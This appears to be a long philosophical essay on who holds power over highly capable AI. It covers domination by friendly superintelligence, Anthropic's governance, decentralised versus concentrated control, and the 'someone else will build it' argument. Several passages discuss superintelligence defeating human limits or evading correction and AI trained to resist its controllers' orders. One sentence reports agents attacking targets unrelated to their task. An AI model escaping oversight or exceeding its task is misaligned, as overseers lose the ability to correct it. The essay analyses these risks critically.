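Who would hold power depends on the kind of AI. If the AI is obedient, its controller has the power, because it does what the controller says. A value-aligned AI acts on good values of its own, so it holds at least some of the power itself. On Lazar's test, an AI very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could have acted otherwise and is not under anyone's effective control.

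Much of the research on superintelligence aims to ensure that it will care about human interests. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that success would not make us free, because a superintelligence that could do whatever it wanted with us would dominate us even if it liked us. Sparrow notes that the pets of kind owners are still pets, in reply to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky.

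One defence of friendly AI is that it could ask people what they want and then do it, like a civil servant. Sparrow accepts that AI can be a useful tool in this way. But citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, whereas researchers who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. People could still advise such a system, but it could ignore them whenever it chose.

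Another defence is that designers might guarantee that the AI will never want to harm anyone. Sparrow answers that the AI could still harm us if it wanted to, so we would depend on its wishes. We would be free only if it *could not* act against us. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and adds that making its motives permanent would also preserve any mistake its designers had made about our interests.

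This last answer is strained. If a system can't want to hurt us, it is odd to say that we live at its mercy, and Sparrow admits that the case pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. The argument works better against the weaker guarantees we are likely to get. No one can inspect a system much cleverer than themselves and be sure what it will want in 30 years, so people would have to trust that it would stay friendly.

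Sparrow comes close to condemning the building of superintelligence in itself. Sparrow argues that if AI research might really lead to superintelligence, we should "think again about the wisdom of researching AI at all", but allows that in some circumstances we should agree to become its pets. The argument is weaker against AI that only matches skilled people and that its overseers can still understand and switch off. If such a system is obedient, the danger of domination comes from the people who control it, and ordinary accountability could in principle remove that danger.

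Automated rule might even make people freer. Hamilton discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion and don't get hungry and make worse decisions. Someone whose benefits depend on a clerk's mood is dominated by that clerk, and a program that applies the same rule to everyone could end that. Sparks and Jayaram add that people must be able to challenge the results, or the program will just carry out the will of whoever wrote it. The claim that algorithms have no will fits a benefits calculator much better than an AI agent that makes its own plans.

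### Good ends, fair procedures and proper authority

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near an infected person. The apps worked properly only with a system built by Google and Apple, which chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't support manual contact tracing. Lazar objects that two companies made this trade-off for everybody, when the health authorities of democratic countries should have made it. Lazar doesn't claim that the companies struck the wrong balance.

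Lazar proposes three standards for power. It must serve justified ends. Those who hold it must follow proper procedures, which means treating like cases alike, giving reasons, allowing appeals and facing dismissal for persistent misconduct. They must also have the authority to hold it, which should come from the people subject to it, especially when it deeply affects their lives. Suppose an AI company decides which medical questions its model will answer. Its rules may prevent a lot of harm and so meet the standard for ends. If users can't get an explanation for a refusal or appeal it, the company fails on procedure. Even with an excellent appeals process, it may fail on authority, because nobody outside the company asked it to control what people can find out about their own health.

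According to Lazar, power over others needs justification because it threatens individual freedom, people's standing as equals and a community's ability to govern itself. These objections apply even when the power serves noble ends. The good it does might override them, but only fair procedures and proper authority can fully resolve them.

Lazar's standards therefore apply to how people use and control AI, and they don't forbid building it. But the standard of authority is hard to meet for a system with worldwide effects, because no electorate includes everyone the system would affect.

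### Whether accountable power is possible

Defenders of powerful AI can point out that governments already hold dangerous powers. An American president can order a nuclear strike, yet few people conclude that the United States should have no president. Democracies also delegate important decisions to unelected judges and central bankers. In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) explains that such delegation works because a legislature, for example, can monitor a central bank, judge its performance and take back its powers.

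Great power can be legitimate, but its legitimacy depends on checks that AI could weaken. Some of these checks are people, such as an officer who refuses an illegal order or an official who leaks a memo. If a government replaced these people with obedient AI systems, its leaders would become much harder to restrain, even if its laws and elections stayed the same.

Overseers also have to understand roughly what they are overseeing. Rost tests an imagined superintelligence with a limited role in government against six conditions, including accountability, freedom from domination and the ability of humans to correct it, and finds that it fails four. Rost thinks better institutions could repair two of the failures. The other two would need new political theory, because citizens couldn't follow the system's reasons or effectively contest its decisions. Checks that normally work independently would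 also tend to fail together. An auditor, a judge and a parliamentary committee can usually catch one another's mistakes, but not if none of them can understand the system.

Rost's analysis is conceptual, with no experiments, and its conclusion depends on how wide the gap in ability is between the AI and its supervisors. Rost notes that weaker supervisors can already partly oversee stronger AI models. If people could use AI systems they trusted to check the ones they didn't, the relevant gap might be smaller than the one between a human and a superintelligence. Designing good checks is much more promising for AI that only matches skilled people.

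Hadshar would give legislators, judges and investigative journalists access to the best AI, so that the executive isn't the only branch that has it, and would require companies and governments to be open about what their systems can do. She is less enthusiastic about audits for secret loyalties, which she thinks would help but might only change who is most likely to seize power.

Developers could also train AI to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers sometimes do. This may be the most direct remedy, but the AI would need its own judgement to tell a lawful order from a coup when events are confusing, and it would have to be able to resist the people in charge of it. The better it is at this, the more everyone depends on its values and on whoever chose them. Letting an AI refuse anybody brings back Sparrow's problem, but its controller would be dangerous if it always obeyed. A sensible compromise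 is an AI that may decline to act but may not take over, since refusing an order, for an AI as for a soldier, doesn't require taking power.

The last reply is that a good outcome may matter more than being able to contest it. A dying patient might gladly accept a new treatment from a company that answers to no one. Lazar allows for this, and Sparrow says only that the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed" to be worth our freedom. Saving millions of lives arguably meets that standard. Some people would prefer one secure ruler to widely shared control if that kept them safe.

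But this reply justifies unaccountable power only if accountable power couldn't deliver the same benefits, and its supporters seldom show that. Requiring a company to accept inspections might delay a drug by some months, but it wouldn't prevent the drug's development. The good outcome also has to last, and companies change owners and kind rulers have successors. If the new owner or ruler is worse, people who have lost the means to object can't get them back by complaining.

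### Four questions, applied to Anthropic

Four questions help to judge how much unaccountable power a developer has:

- Who can overrule its decisions?
- Who can inspect its systems and its rules?
- Who can remove its leaders?
- Can people reverse the arrangement if it turns out badly?

In each case, it matters whether the answer includes anyone outside the company and whether that person could still act if the company's AI became far more capable.

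Anthropic is a convenient example because it had to describe its structure to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), the filing for a planned sale of shares. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic describes the trust as having five trustees, under rules meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. After the sale, a company belonging to the seven co-founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

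Ordinary shareholders therefore can't overrule Anthropic's leaders, but the directors can. The trust's powers are less clear. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it acts mainly through the directors it picks. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

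Governments can overrule all of them by passing a law. The people whom Anthropic's AI affects have no vote in the company. Its directors have a duty to consider them, but under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it. The directors must weigh the interests of a translator who loses her job, for example, but she can't contest their decision if they do it badly. Pettit thinks freedom requires the standing to contest such decisions.

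Inspection depends largely on the company's consent. Mowshowitz understands the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who examine its work from within. This is valuable, but unless a law requires their access, the company can ask them to leave. Outsiders also can't check the rules that govern the trust because, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust agreement isn't public.

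On paper, the trust could replace enough directors to have the chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed. According to loops, it was entitled to choose four of the seven directors, but one of those seats was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock-exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The trustees choose their own successors, so the public has no say in who oversees the company on its behalf.

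A formal power to dismiss a leader may also fail when someone uses it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within a week, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The staff kept a leader by threatening to withhold their work, the same power Germany's civil servants had used to remove one. If AI had been doing most of OpenAI's work, the threat would have had little effect, and the result would have depended on who controlled the AI.

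It is also unclear how easily anyone could reverse Anthropic's arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, but loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and presumes that it is in the unpublished agreement. The founders' majority doesn't shrink when the company sells more shares. KSL reports that once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms, which companies once used to slow down hostile takeovers, would slow down reformers just as well.

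Anthropic's structure protects it from impatient investors, which could make it easier to delay a dangerous model when delay costs money. It offers much less protection from the founders, and it gives almost none of the people who would live with the results a formal say. Changing the share classes again wouldn't fix that. A law that gave independent inspectors a right of entry and let a regulator stop a release would do more, at least for the citizens of the country that passed it.

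## Deciding whether decentralised control makes building justified

A regulator who can stop a release takes some power away from a company's founders. Some critics of concentrated power would go further and spread control of highly capable AI among many people, firms or states. Konwinski argues that both progress and legitimacy come from broad participation rather than gated authority. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) accepts that AI systems will become far more intelligent than people, but rejects the conclusion that only governments and a few labs should have access to them. These are reasons to prefer decentralised to concentrated control, but they don't show that anyone may build the AI in the first place. One can consistently believe that building would be less harmful under decentralised control and still wrong.

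### Less bad and permissible

An option can be less bad than another and still be impermissible, meaning that it is wrong to choose it. A food inspector can rank three filthy restaurants by their risk of food poisoning and still close all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* makes the same point about possible worlds. A world can be unacceptable and still rank above every other unacceptable world.

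Many ordinary duties apply only after somebody has broken another duty. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples. You shouldn't hurt your friend, but if you have, you should apologise. You should return library books on time, but if you don't, you must pay the fine. Paying the fine doesn't make it right to return books late.

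In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester showed that this way of talking can seem to lead to a contradiction. His example was that one ought not to murder, but if one does, one ought to do it gently. The table lists the steps of his argument, as given in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin, 2023), next to a parallel argument about AI.

| Step | Murder | AI |
|---|---|---|
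| 1. A duty | Smith ought not to murder Jones | The company ought not to build the system |
| 2. A duty if step 1 is broken | If Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently | If the company builds the system, it ought to decentralise control |
| 3. A fact | Smith murders Jones | The company builds the system |
| 4. From steps 2 and 3 | Smith ought to murder Jones gently | The company ought to build the system with decentralised control |
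| 5. From step 4 | Smith ought to murder Jones | The company ought to build the system |

Step 5 relies on a rule of standard deontic logic, the formal study of duties. Under this rule, a duty to do one thing implies a duty to do anything it necessarily involves. Nobody can murder gently without murdering, so Smith apparently has a duty to murder, which contradicts step 1. The column on AI contains the same faulty inference from "less bad" to "justified".

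Joaquin reports that philosophers still disagree about how to fix this. Some reject the rule behind step 5, which has other odd results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, it turns a duty to post a letter into a duty to post it or burn it, which one could fulfil by burning it. Joaquin thinks duties apply to instructions rather than to facts, which would make Forrester's argument badly formulated from the start. Other philosophers stop the argument at step 4 by reading step 2 as a ranking of possible worlds. On this reading, the best worlds where Smith murders Jones are those where he does it gently, but the best worlds overall contain no murder.

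These repairs all keep the judgement that Smith shouldn't murder but should be gentle if he does. That judgement is plainly consistent, so the logic has to change. The corresponding judgement about AI is plainly consistent too.

Philosophers who stop the argument at step 4 often allow an exception when it is too late to prevent the wrong. On this view, a company that can still decide not to build AI can't use its duty to decentralise as a reason to go ahead. But once the system exists and nobody can undo it, people who opposed the project may have to help divide control over it.

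Whether decentralised control makes building highly capable AI justified depends on why building it would otherwise be wrong. An anaesthetic completely removes the objection to cutting open a conscious patient, but gentleness leaves the main objection to murder in place. If the only objection to building is that a few people would dominate everyone else, real decentralisation would remove it. But decentralisation would not remove the objection that the system might kill people who never agreed to the risk, because that risk remains even when many people own the system.

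Consequentialists who think we ought to choose the best available option have less need to distinguish the best option from a justified one. But they have to count not building among the options. The better of concentrated and decentralised AI may still be worse than building neither.

### One secure ruler or many holders

In 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it published a debate about how dangerous it would be if powerful AI obeyed one person or a few. They exchanged private drafts for about ten rounds over a month, each strengthening his statement in response to the other's, and still disagreed when they published.

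cousin_it argues that an elite commanding obedient AI would mistreat everyone else. The more absolute a ruler's power has been, he says, the worse the subjects have usually fared. King Leopold II was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese, over whom he had far more power. Leopold wanted Congolese labour, which a ruler with AI wouldn't need, but the early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans either, and that didn't protect them. A ruler too rich to covet anyone's land might still create new creatures that he liked better than us.

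Even a well-meaning ruler could force an ideology or a religion on everybody. cousin_it doubts that a wise AI adviser would prevent this, because rulers like yes-men and would insist on an AI that agreed with them. After years of agreement, a ruler might come to see other people as less important or less real. If several such rulers competed, helping ordinary people would put a ruler at a disadvantage, so the winners would probably be those who cared least about ordinary people.

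cousin_it therefore prefers many AIs with many owners. His historical example is India, where famines that had killed millions under British rule ended with independence. This is a little too neat, since India had serious food shortages later, but nothing on the scale of the Bengal famine of 1943. He also doubts that one person with a powerful AI could threaten the whole world, because everyone else's technology would improve too. Somebody else's AI could cure a virus made in a basement, and a police drone could shoot down an assassin's drone. In his view, small AI would mainly be useful for self-reliance and small-scale resistance to power.

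Herd thinks these historical examples are misleading because no past ruler was secure. Monarchs who lost power often risked torture and death for themselves and their families, and that risk made them worse. In his view, power corrupts mostly because people have to compete for it. He argues that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that a ruler with nothing left to fear would become kinder over time.

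Herd attributes much of the suffering under past rulers to greed or ignorance. Russian nobles seem to have treated their serfs worst when they faced financial ruin, though Herd says he knows about this period only from asking AI models. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production and had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled output in later years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would not need to exploit anyone and would get much better advice. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent. For the people most likely to gain such control, he puts the risk of a truly horrific ruler at 1 to 10 per cent, and stresses that he is very uncertain.

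Herd worries more about wide distribution. He compares an AI that can improve itself and invent weapons to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. If many people had such an AI, somebody vicious might strike first and win. Preventing this could require watching everybody, and the watchers would then hold the concentrated power that distribution was supposed to avoid.

This argument covers only AI that could take over the world, create superweapons or quickly build other AI that could. Herd thinks wide access to today's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, probably makes the world safer. He would be undecided between one holder and many if there were no serious danger of misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers never intended. Each extra holder is another person who might build misaligned AI.

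The historical cases don't settle the dispute. Leopold wanted rubber and American settlers wanted land, as Herd points out, so neither case shows how a ruler would treat subjects who had nothing he wanted. But Herd has no example of a secure, all-powerful ruler who became kind, and he admits that his psychological evidence is indirect. His argument is weakest where it relies on the AI being an honest adviser. He says that a ruler would have to ask a superintelligence for flattery and would remember having asked, but many powerful people have been happy to ask. One reader suggested imagining the ruler as a three-year-old who gets everything they want from the AI and is challenged only on request, and it's hard to believe that this child would grow up wise.

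Even if secure power improves people, that offers little reassurance while companies and states are still competing for it. Herd agrees that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, and his kind ruler would have to emerge from that competition.

According to Herd, both of them think it better not to build superintelligence at all, or to build a value-aligned one. cousin_it confirms this, stating a preference for not building powerful AI, or else building AI that follows human morality instead of a particular person's orders. "Powerful AI" may cover more than superintelligence, so cousin_it's preference could be broader. Neither says that building would be morally wrong. They are ranking two options that both would rather avoid, so it would be a mistake to quote either as a supporter of building.

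### How many holders are as dangerous as one ruler

Suppose that a single ruler has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each of many independent holders has a 0.01 per cent chance. These figures are invented, though 5 per cent falls within Herd's range for a horrific ruler. The chance that at least one of *n* holders causes a catastrophe is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

which reaches 5 per cent at about 513 holders. With fewer holders than that, dividing control is safer than having one ruler. With more, it is more dangerous. The table shows how other assumptions change the number.

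| Assumption | Holders who are as dangerous as one ruler |
|---|---|
| The ruler's risk is 5% | 513 |
| The ruler's risk is 1% | About 100 |
| The ruler's risk is 10% | About 1,050 |
| The ruler's risk is 5%, and holders stop nine in ten of one another's attempts | About 5,130 |
| The ruler's risk is 5%, but 3 points of it come from a flaw in the AI that every copy shares | About 208 |

cousin_it would say that the ruler's risk is far too low in every row, because he expects ordinary rulers to mistreat people, not just the rare sadist. If a single ruler had a 60 per cent chance of doing something as bad as the catastrophe, it would take about 9,160 holders to be equally dangerous.

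Mutual defence helps a great deal, but it has to keep improving as the number of holders grows. If the number doubles, each attempt has to become half as likely to succeed for the total risk to stay roughly the same. At the extreme, if eight billion people each had a 0.01 per cent chance of attempting a catastrophe, we should expect 800,000 attempts. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, defence could fail only about once in 16 million attempts.

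Dividing control doesn't reduce the risk of shared failures. If every holder runs a copy of the same model and that model has a hidden flaw, the holders can't protect one another from it, because all their systems may fail at the same time. But dependence between holders doesn't always increase the danger. If all 513 holders were certain to misbehave together or not at all, the chance of a catastrophe would be only 0.01 per cent.

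The calculation also assumes that the holders are equally strong. One of the 513 might instead have most of the world's computing power and be as dangerous as the single ruler, while the other 512 still pose their small separate risks. The total risk would then be almost 10 per cent, about twice as high as with one ruler or 513 equal holders. The strongest holder might suppress the others' attempts, which would bring the risk back towards 5 per cent. But then, as Herd says, it could probably crush any opposition too, so control would not be decentralised in practice.

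### Four kinds of decentralised control

People use "decentralised" for arrangements in which very different numbers of people or organisations control AI. Publishing a model's weights could put millions in control, because anyone with suitable hardware can run and change the model. No company or government can then withdraw access, which protects users from a hostile owner but also means that a mistaken release can't be undone. Open weights also don't equalise power, because a company with a large data centre may run hundreds of thousands of copies while a student runs one on a rented computer.

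When several rival firms control the strongest AI, only a few organisations hold it, and customers can leave a firm that treats them badly. The firms can also refuse dangerous requests, such as help with making a weapon. But they write the rules on what to refuse, and people who aren't customers have no influence over those rules. Competition may also make the firms rush. A world with five competing AI companies could therefore avoid dictatorship but still face a higher risk that one of them releases an unsafe system.

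Dividing control among many states would make it harder for one government to rule the world, but each state could still use AI to control its own citizens. Nuclear deterrence offers some hope that rival states would leave one another alone. Herd thinks deterrence might work for a while, but doubts that it would stay stable as AI kept inventing new weapons. Countries without advanced AI would also remain exposed to the decisions of those that had it.

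Another approach is to divide authority among public bodies and associations, so that each has limited powers and none controls a whole area of life. The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation water. Farmers in eastern Spain run their own irrigation system and bear the consequences of their decisions. Local associations allocate the water in each canal, and a tribunal has met outside Valencia's cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries to settle disputes between them.

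For AI, Cosmos would rely mostly on institutions that already exist. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a public hospital could decline to buy the tools. An AI company would then have to satisfy many organisations instead of one regulator. A reader of the essay was wary of giving professions this power because taxi drivers, for example, might declare driverless cars unsafe just to protect their jobs.

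*AI as commons* favours community ownership, with shared computing cooperatives and local collections of models. Cosmos doubts that this could work for the most powerful systems, because somebody would have to decide who belongs to the community, pay for the chips and stop a well-organised minority from taking over. This is a strong practical objection, but the professional bodies that Cosmos prefers also leave a serious gap. Cosmos acknowledges that they can't stop a handful of labs from controlling the most powerful models. A licensing board decides whether doctors may use a system, so it offers no protection from one that is already dangerous during training.

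### Open-weight models and the attacks of late 2026

Developers can make open-weight models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. Herd hopes developers will do this once models have truly dangerous abilities, but doubts they are on track to remove some abilities while keeping others. Once the weights are public, a criminal with enough skill and computing power can also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

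On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers were using software built for testing an organisation's own defences, together with cheap, capable open models or access from illegal resellers. The NCSC had earlier forecast that capable open-source models would probably make such tools easier to build.

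This is good evidence that criminals use open-weight models, but much weaker evidence that keeping weights secret would stop them. Illegal resellers offer access to models that run on companies' own servers, so criminals had access to those too. The NCSC didn't say how many attacks involved each kind of model. It also said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new abilities. AI added speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost. The extra attacks are a real harm, but so far they look more like a crime wave than the start of a catastrophe. We can't infer from them what would happen if an open-weight model could help somebody start a pandemic.

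### Technology that favours defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the best-known case for decentralised safety in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argues that people need a strong protector when attacking is easier than defending, and that this protector gains power as a result. Small communities can look after themselves if defending is easier, as the Swiss did with the help of their mountains. Buterin therefore wants to speed up technology that protects people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as air filtration against epidemics and more secure software. He calls this programme "d/acc", which can stand for defensive or decentralised acceleration.

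Cybersecurity is the best test of this idea so far, and the results are mixed. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, Britain's AI Security Institute and the NCSC describe how defenders can use AI to harden their systems and detect threats better.

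But attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, according to a senior NCSC official cited in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). That is plausible because an attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's computer, while a hospital can't let an agent experiment on the machines that keep patients alive. Defenders also have to install a patch before it protects them. In early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws companies were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the marked rise in attacks.

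Herd objects that wide distribution of very powerful AI is safe only if defence wins in every field of conflict. Even excellent cybersecurity, for example, wouldn't protect people from attacks in other fields. If there are ten independent fields and defence has a 95 per cent chance of winning in each, the chance that it wins in all ten is only about 60 per cent.

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives a reason to think some fields may favour attack. It uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a cheap, simple method that would let a small group of ordinary people do catastrophic damage to humanity. Whether a recipe works can depend on what else people have invented. For example, a deadly virus might do little harm to a population that is already immune, so developing defences early can be very valuable. But some recipes may have no defence, such as a machine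 that copies itself and spreads faster than anyone can destroy it. The only protection would then be to prevent anyone from discovering the recipe.

Nobody knows of such a recipe today. Nielsen expects people to find some eventually, and sooner with superintelligence, but calls this an opinion and doesn't argue for it in detail. cousin_it considers self-replicating weapons the most likely danger and replies that the world's "immune systems" are improving too. He concedes that this doesn't cover every possibility, but thinks a few all-powerful rulers are a much more certain danger than a superweapon in somebody's basement.

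Buterin also discussed, in a January 2025 essay, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if defence fell behind and milder measures weren't enough. Countries would have to agree in advance on who could trigger the cut. So even a leading advocate of decentralisation sees a possible need for one control that covers everybody.

Defensive technologies are worth having whether or not anyone builds highly capable AI, since clean air and secure software protect people from ordinary diseases and thieves. The benefits of these technologies therefore don't count in favour of building such AI, except for defences that only it could provide.

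### The 100 people with divided control

In the first invented project, most of the gains go to the ten owners and there is a 15 per cent chance that everybody dies. Suppose that 10 percentage points of this risk come from the AI escaping control and 5 from misuse by whoever controls it. At best, decentralising control would remove all the risk of misuse without adding any new risk, which would lower the total to 10 per cent.

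| Measure | Nobody builds | Concentrated control, 15% risk | Divided control, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 4,400 | 5,142.5 | 5,445 |
| Expected total of square roots | 648 | 614 | 650 |
| Expected score of each worst-off person | 20 | 12.75 | 13.5 |

Divided control is better than concentrated control on every measure. Under the priority view, applied to each outcome using square roots, dividing control makes building justified, because building then scores slightly higher than not building. Under Hansson's criterion, dividing control makes building less bad but still unjustified, because the prospects of the 30 worst-off people improve but remain much worse than if nobody had built the system.

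That would change if divided control also gave the worst-off enough bargaining power to claim a larger share. At a 10 per cent risk, a successful project would have to give them a little over 22 points each, instead of 15, for them to be better off than if nobody built.

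## Answering the argument that someone else will build it anyway

A developer can accept every objection to building highly capable AI and still go ahead, on the grounds that somebody else would build it anyway. If that is true, refusing would spare nobody the risk and would only put a less careful developer in charge. The argument changes the baseline for judging the decision from a world without the system to a world in which a rival builds it.

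### The argument as developers make it

OpenAI was founded partly on this argument. In a May 2015 email later made public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Six years later, former OpenAI employees who wanted a more careful approach founded Anthropic.

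Anthropic's chief executive still uses a version of the argument that someone else will build it anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) adds that a careful company can make the whole industry safer, because other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes and have to match its good practices to attract the best staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in that practice.

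Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. This argument is better than the one in Altman's email because a company can influence its competitors no matter who builds highly capable AI first. But Amodei also relies on the older argument when he rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

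### What has to be true

The argument assumes that others will build the system at about the same time, and less safely or less fairly. It also assumes that adding one more developer won't speed up the race or make an agreement to slow down less likely.

Others have already built systems like today's, so the argument that someone else will build it anyway is about the next, more dangerous systems. Good evidence for this argument would show that rivals have the chips, money and staff to continue alone, and that their governments would let them. A rival that mostly copies the leader might not get much further if the leader stopped.

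*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These gaps show how quickly followers catch up with a leader, but not how fast they would progress without one, since they may benefit from the leader's work. Better evidence would be how long rivals took to independently make advances that nobody had published or released.

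Outside evaluators would have to give every developer the same tests to show that rivals would be less safe. Comparing developers' binding commitments to share the gains would help show whether rivals would be less fair. The record of accidents only modestly supports the idea that some companies are much safer than others. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, but says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Developers also have a motive to believe that they are more careful than their rivals.

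The assumption that joining doesn't speed up the race is the weakest. Amodei says a leading company can pull others upward more forcefully, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei accepts. One could test the assumption by checking whether rivals raised their spending or released models earlier in response to a new competitor.

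A new developer can make an agreement harder to reach, because one more party has to sign it and one more company has money to lose. It can also become an influential supporter of an agreement. The best evidence of whether a developer helps or hinders agreement is how it behaves when a legislature proposes a rule that would bind it.

Even if the argument holds for each developer, it may not hold for all of them together. Suppose three companies each keep building a system because the other two would build it anyway. Each is right that stopping alone would achieve little, but if all three stopped, the system might not arrive for many years.

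### A careful company that brings the date forward

A consequentialist can accept a somewhat faster race if the extra care outweighs the lost time. Suppose a careless developer's system would have a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone if launched today, and a careful company's system would have a 20 per cent chance. Safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The careless developer would launch in ten years if it had no competition, but the careful company's entry brings the launch forward to year five.

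| What happens | Launch | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The careless developer is alone | Year 10 | 10.5% |
| The careful company launches instead, without a faster race | Year 10 | 7.0% |
| The careful company launches instead, after a faster race | Year 5 | 11.8% |
| Both launch after a faster race, with independent risks | Year 5 | 27.4% |

In this example, being a third safer reduces the risk as much as about 3.8 years of safety research. The careful company therefore lowers the risk only if it replaces the careless one and brings the launch forward by less than that amount of time. If both launch in year five, the risk is still 22 per cent, even when the careless company copies all of the careful one's methods.

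An earlier launch also brings the benefits sooner. In Bostrom's basic model, which counts only people now alive, a launch by the careful company in year five gives an average of about 1,094 more years of life, compared with 985 for the careless developer's launch in year ten. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the two launches would be almost equal, at about 51 years each. Someone who accepts the larger figures could favour joining the race even though it makes extinction more likely. But the developer would then be defending speed, and could no longer claim to be reducing the danger.

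The argument also requires more certainty about the rival than it seems to. Suppose the first invented project with 100 people has a 15 per cent risk, and a rival might build the same system with a 25 per cent risk, but won't if the company builds it first. The worst-off can expect a score of 20 if nobody builds, 12.75 if the company does and 11.25 if the rival does. The company's project therefore improves their prospects only if the rival is more than about 83 per cent likely to build. If the company puts that chance at 70 per cent, it can't justify building as a way to protect the worst-off, because by its own estimate building would make their prospects worse.

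### Whether somebody else's wrong excuses mine

Suppose a family goes on holiday and leaves the front door open, and thieves are certain to empty the house by morning. That doesn't entitle a passer-by to take the television. Deontologists can likewise argue that if it is wrong for an AI developer to endanger people who never agreed to the risk, it is still wrong when a rival is about to do the same.

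In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, including that somebody else will do the harm if I don't and that my own contribution is too small to matter. To answer the second, Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that we have to count each bandit's tiny share of the harm. Similarly, 5,000 employees can together bring a dangerous system forward by a year, even though each accounts for less than two hours of it.

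Glover is more sympathetic to the excuse that somebody else would do it. If the replacement would do the same harm, refusing doesn't help the victims. But a refusal may influence other people, and someone who accepts the excuse once may accept it more easily the next time. Glover also considers Alexander Solzhenitsyn's principle that lies may come into the world, but not through me. Its weakness is that a person can care more about their own innocence than about what happens to the victims.

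A defender of careful developers can reply that reducing harm from inside is different from joining in. A neighbour who takes a family's television home to keep it safe does nothing wrong, even though he looks like a thief. His act is acceptable because it harms nobody, he will return the television, and he can assume the family would agree. An AI company, by contrast, creates a new danger and keeps much of the profit, and Häggström worries that Amodei will go ahead without asking for anyone's informed consent.

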